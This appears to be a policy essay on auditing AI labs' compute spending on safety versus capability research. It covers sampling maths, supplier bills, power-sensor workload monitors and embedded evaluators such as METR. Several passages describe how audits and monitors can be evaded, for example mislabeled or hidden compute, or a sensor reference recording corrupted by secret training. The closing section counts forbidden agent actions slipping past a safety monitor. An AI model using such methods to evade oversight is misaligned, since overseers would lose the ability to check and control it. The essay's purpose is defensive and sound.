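| Monitoring | The model, the amount of text, and the job that the monitor watches |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now do much of the research. If an employee asks an agent to find out why a model lies, and the agent starts 200 small training runs, the links let an auditor trace all 200 to one request and judge them together.

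Next, the lab sorts the jobs into capability research and other work using Dean and Larsen's strict rule, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also converts the different chips to a common unit. The auditor should test the AI classifier on jobs that people have already sorted, since one systematic mistake could affect thousands of entries.

The lab also has to estimate its idle compute. An idle chip produces no job record, so the easiest estimate is the hours the chips could have provided minus the hours in the log. But this also counts unlogged work as idle. In Dean and Larsen's example accounts, 7 percent of compute is idle and only 4 percent goes to non-capability R&D. If the auditor doesn't check the idle figure, the lab could use it to hide a research program larger than its whole safety effort.

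The lab then publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false reporting has consequences. They would start with the safety framework California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial filings or a regulation with strong penalties. They expect this to improve checks inside the company too, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure the figures were right.

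### Mislabeled compute and hidden compute

According to Lifland, the outside auditor then has to establish whether the compute in the records was used as the lab claims, and separately whether the lab uses any compute that isn't in the records. Code, datasets and interviews can show whether a logged job was safety research, but they can't reveal a data center that is missing from the log. To find one, the auditor needs contracts, bills, electricity records and site visits.

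Hidden compute affects some claims more than others. Suppose a lab reports 100 units of compute, with 6 for safety research and 15 for capability research, but runs another 10 units of capability research that it doesn't report. Its true safety share is 5.5 percent, only slightly below the reported 6. But it does two-thirds more capability research than it reports, and if it promised to stay below a 15 percent cap, it would be at 23 percent. An auditor checking a safety share should therefore spend most of the time checking how the lab labels its compute, while one checking a cap has to put as much effort into searching for hidden compute as into checking labels.

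A disclosure can mislead because staff label capability work as safety work, run it on unrecorded computers, or make it look like customer use. Someone could also falsify the records. Dean and Larsen worry most about mislabeling and unrecorded computers, partly because these can happen without deliberate deception. For example, a manager with a target to meet may sincerely come to see a borderline project as safety work. They want each report to state explicitly that the company neither mislabels work nor runs it on unrecorded computers, so that anyone who signs the report has to ask whether this is true. They also warn that some staff could conspire without the leadership knowing.

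### A sampling example

A frontier lab runs too many jobs for an auditor to examine each one. Suppose a lab reports that 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety research, spread over 1,000 safety projects. The auditor can draw projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If one project used a fifth of the safety compute, 30 draws would include it with a probability of 99.9 percent. If every project had the same chance, the probability would be only 3 percent, and the auditor would mostly examine small experiments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly suggests that international inspectors begin with the jobs that use the most compute.

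Drawing projects this way also keeps the calculation simple. The fraction of draws that turn out to be mislabeled is a fair estimate of *m*, the fraction of the safety compute that is mislabeled:

true safety share = reported safety share × (1 − m)

Suppose the auditor draws 30 projects and concludes that 3 were capability research. The best estimate of *m* is 10 percent, which lowers the safety share from 6 to 5.4 percent. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for this sample and for a larger sample with the same error rate.

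| Projects drawn | Found mislabeled | Likely range for *m* | Likely range for the safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2–27% | 4.4–5.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 5–18% | 4.9–5.7% |
| 300 | 30 | 7–14% | 5.2–5.6% |

Checking thirty projects is enough to show that the lab didn't make up its 6 percent figure, but not to detect a fall of half a percentage point between two reports. Checking more soon becomes expensive. If each project takes an expert three hours, checking 100 every two weeks would take about four experts working full time.

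These ranges assume that the auditor always recognizes a mislabeled project. If the auditor misses half of them, the 3 found imply that *m* is about 20 percent, and the safety share falls to 4.8 percent.

The sample also covers only mistakes that make the safety share too high. The other 94 percent of R&D compute might include safety work that the lab recorded as capability research. If 1 percent of that compute were safety work, the safety share would rise by almost one percentage point. Even if the auditor checked 100 capability projects and found no mistakes, up to about 3 percent of that compute could still be mislabeled. A lab seldom has a reason to hide safety work, so the auditor can avoid this problem by confirming a minimum, such as "at least 4.4 percent of R&D compute went to safety research".

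### The estimate of 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a tight limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This is a forecast for a proposed system, based on their own analysis of possible attacks and defenses. A trial at one lab, with a separate team trying to hide work from the auditor, would be much better evidence.

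An audit with an error of this size could confirm that a lab had greatly slowed its capability research, but it could not verify a small safety share. If the error means 6 percent of all the lab's compute, a lab that reports 15 percent for capability research might use 21 percent, which is still far below the 64 percent in the example accounts. But the same accounts give only 4 percent to non-capability R&D, which is less than the possible error. To check a share that small, the auditor has to examine the safety projects directly, as in the sampling example.

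### Records from suppliers

An auditor looking for hidden compute should start with the bills. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's contracts for AI chips come to about $800 billion. An auditor can compare the bills under such contracts with the log. Suppose suppliers billed a lab for a million chips over two weeks, which is 336 million chip-hours, but the log accounts for only 330 million, including idle time. The missing 6 million chip-hours, or 1.8 percent, might result from a late delivery, a billing error or unlogged research, so the auditor should ask the suppliers as well as the lab.

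Cloud companies have records, which the lab can't edit, of when they switched on each group of chips and how much electricity it used. These records mostly show how much compute the lab used, not what it was for. A lab that rents from several providers can move work between them, so somebody has to add up all their records for the same period. Amazon and Google sell compute to Anthropic and own part of the company, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as neutral sources.

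Compute bills also leave out research that a lab does with another company's models, a possibility Lifland mentions. An auditor would have to look for payments to other AI companies and ask what the staff used those services for.

### Measuring what a chip does

A chip's power draw varies from moment to moment, in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one. A sensor on the power cable can record this pattern without relying on the lab's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models as they ran and as they trained in three ways, along with 25 conditions that didn't involve AI, including an idle chip.

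*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a classifier that told training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for families of models it hadn't seen. It detected only 48 to 88 percent of one unfamiliar kind of disguised training, but adding a second test raised that to at least 98 percent.

A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson instead tried training a program only on permitted work. The lab declares what a chip will do, the auditor records the chip doing it, and the program flags anything that looks different.

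Kimpson tested this on one H200 chip with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

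The method depends on the reference, the set of recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the auditor can see the problem. A corrupt reference is more dangerous because if the lab secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that most resembled permitted work.

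An auditor therefore has to supervise the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. The recording should cover several days, because a short reference from one day flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Later, the auditor should run some training on purpose to check whether the monitor flags it. This test has to include training that closely resembles the permitted work, because even the corrupted monitor flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training.

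Kimpson's experiment was far smaller than training at a frontier lab, with one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Auditors could watch a random sample of chips and follow up only repeated alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

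In an audit of compute accounts, the most practical early use of sensors may be to check the idle figure, by putting them on a random sample of the chips that the lab reports as idle. The method would need more testing first, because Kimpson's monitor flagged 9 percent of one idle recording but 0.1 percent of the idle recordings from the day before.

Cryptography can help with the part of the log that covers customers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves mathematically that this model produced each response. An auditor could use these proofs to confirm that a response to a customer came from the declared model, but not to find out what other chips were doing. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), Lui notes that methods for checking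 how models run also need a way to account for undeclared computation. Lui warns against relying only on these methods, because checking training directly, though probably harder, would allow some training to continue during a slowdown.

None of these tools is ready for a treaty between countries that distrust each other, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. An audit of a cooperating lab can start much sooner, because the auditor can also read the lab's code and bills and question its staff.

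### Why sensors can't recognize safety research

Even with a perfect sensor, an auditor could learn only whether a chip was training a model or running one. Labs do both for safety research and for capability research.

| | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Teaching it to refuse to help with a crime | Teaching it to write better code |
| Running a model | Testing whether it hides its actions | Having it design experiments for the next model |

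The two training examples could use the same model, chips and software, and differ only in their data. The electrical current wouldn't reliably show which one helps safety. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor flagged every window of a training run that threw away all its updates, just as it flagged training that kept them. The monitor therefore can't show whether a model learned anything, let alone what it learned or why the lab wanted it to.

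*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that international inspectors will need to know more than a model's total training compute or the split between training and running models. The split shows very little about the share of compute that goes to safety. If a lab moves a tenth of its chips from training to running models, it might be testing its models more thoroughly, or it might be using thousands more agents to speed up capability research. To tell which, an auditor has to read the code and the instructions to the agents, and ask the teams how they used the results.

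### Evaluators inside the lab

Anthropic has started to let outsiders do this kind of work. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for its rivals.

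A month later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have equipment and workspace at the company and can use its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, although the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

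An evaluator who is present during development can learn things that are hard to find out afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo tests models for deceptive behavior and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the argument also applies to spending. An evaluator who arrives in the last two weeks can read the compute log, but may have trouble finding out why a team classified a project as safety work five months earlier, which an evaluator who had attended the team's meetings would know.

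The public may not see the evidence that an auditor is given. METR had extensive access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A resource audit therefore needs its own written terms, which should let the auditor see the job log and the suppliers' bills, choose which projects to examine, and publish the resulting figures.

### Who pays and who is qualified

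Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and most of them will presumably choose and pay their own. A lab can then replace an auditor who objects too often. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under detailed standards and can lose their license or be sued if they approve false figures. Auditors of compute accounts don't yet have comparable standards.

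A better arrangement would have labs pay into a common fund and a public body assign the auditors. The money is a minor obstacle, because ten auditors at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its early 2026 rate.

Donations are another way to avoid payments from labs. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This makes it less dependent on any company, though readers would want to know whether its donors own shares in the labs it assesses.

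Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may find the operational part hard to meet, because it works at Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and has used free access to the company's models to analyze data.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

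The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law. California's AB 1 would give auditors inside labs a similar legal basis. METR's size matters too, because checking 100 projects every two weeks would occupy most of a six-person team.

Social ties are a more serious problem for an opinion about risk than for an audit of chip-hours, because a second auditor can check the chip-hours by drawing another sample from the same log and comparing the results. The first auditor should therefore record which projects were drawn and the reason for each decision. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point when she told TechCrunch, as quoted by EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

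The audit needs people from several professions. Accountants can compare bills with logs but may not recognize capability research in a folder of code. Machine learning researchers can recognize it, but many have worked at a lab or hope to, which may bias them. A good team would also include an engineer who knows how large computing clusters assign jobs and could notice missing records. The people who judge whether work is labeled correctly should come from outside the lab's usual collaborators, even if they need a few extra weeks to learn its systems.

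Calling an organization an auditor can also imply more checking than it has done. METR once published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to explain that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its role has grown since then, but the distinction between an audit and more limited work is still useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices, which is a much larger task than checking compute accounts. A lab that has passed only an audit of its compute accounts shouldn't advertise it as approval of its safety.

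### Spending and risk

Anthropic's risk report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In METR's October 2026 review of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which a safety budget pays for. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

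The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and their review was fairly light. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor could have confirmed every chip-hour that Anthropic used for monitoring without discovering this, because the weakness was in how well the monitoring worked.

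Cotra finds labs' claims about risk too vague to audit, and points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A claim about compute can be much more precise and therefore easier to audit. But if auditors concentrate on what they can count, labs may work on producing good accounts instead of finding better ways to measure danger.

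An audit of resource use can help assess risk if the lab connects it to tests of the results. Suppose a lab promises to double the compute for monitoring its agents. Auditors can confirm the chip-hours, and outside testers can try to get the same set of forbidden actions past the monitor before and after the increase. If the monitor missed 20 of 100 attempts before and misses 19 afterwards, the lab kept its promise but still needs a better monitor.
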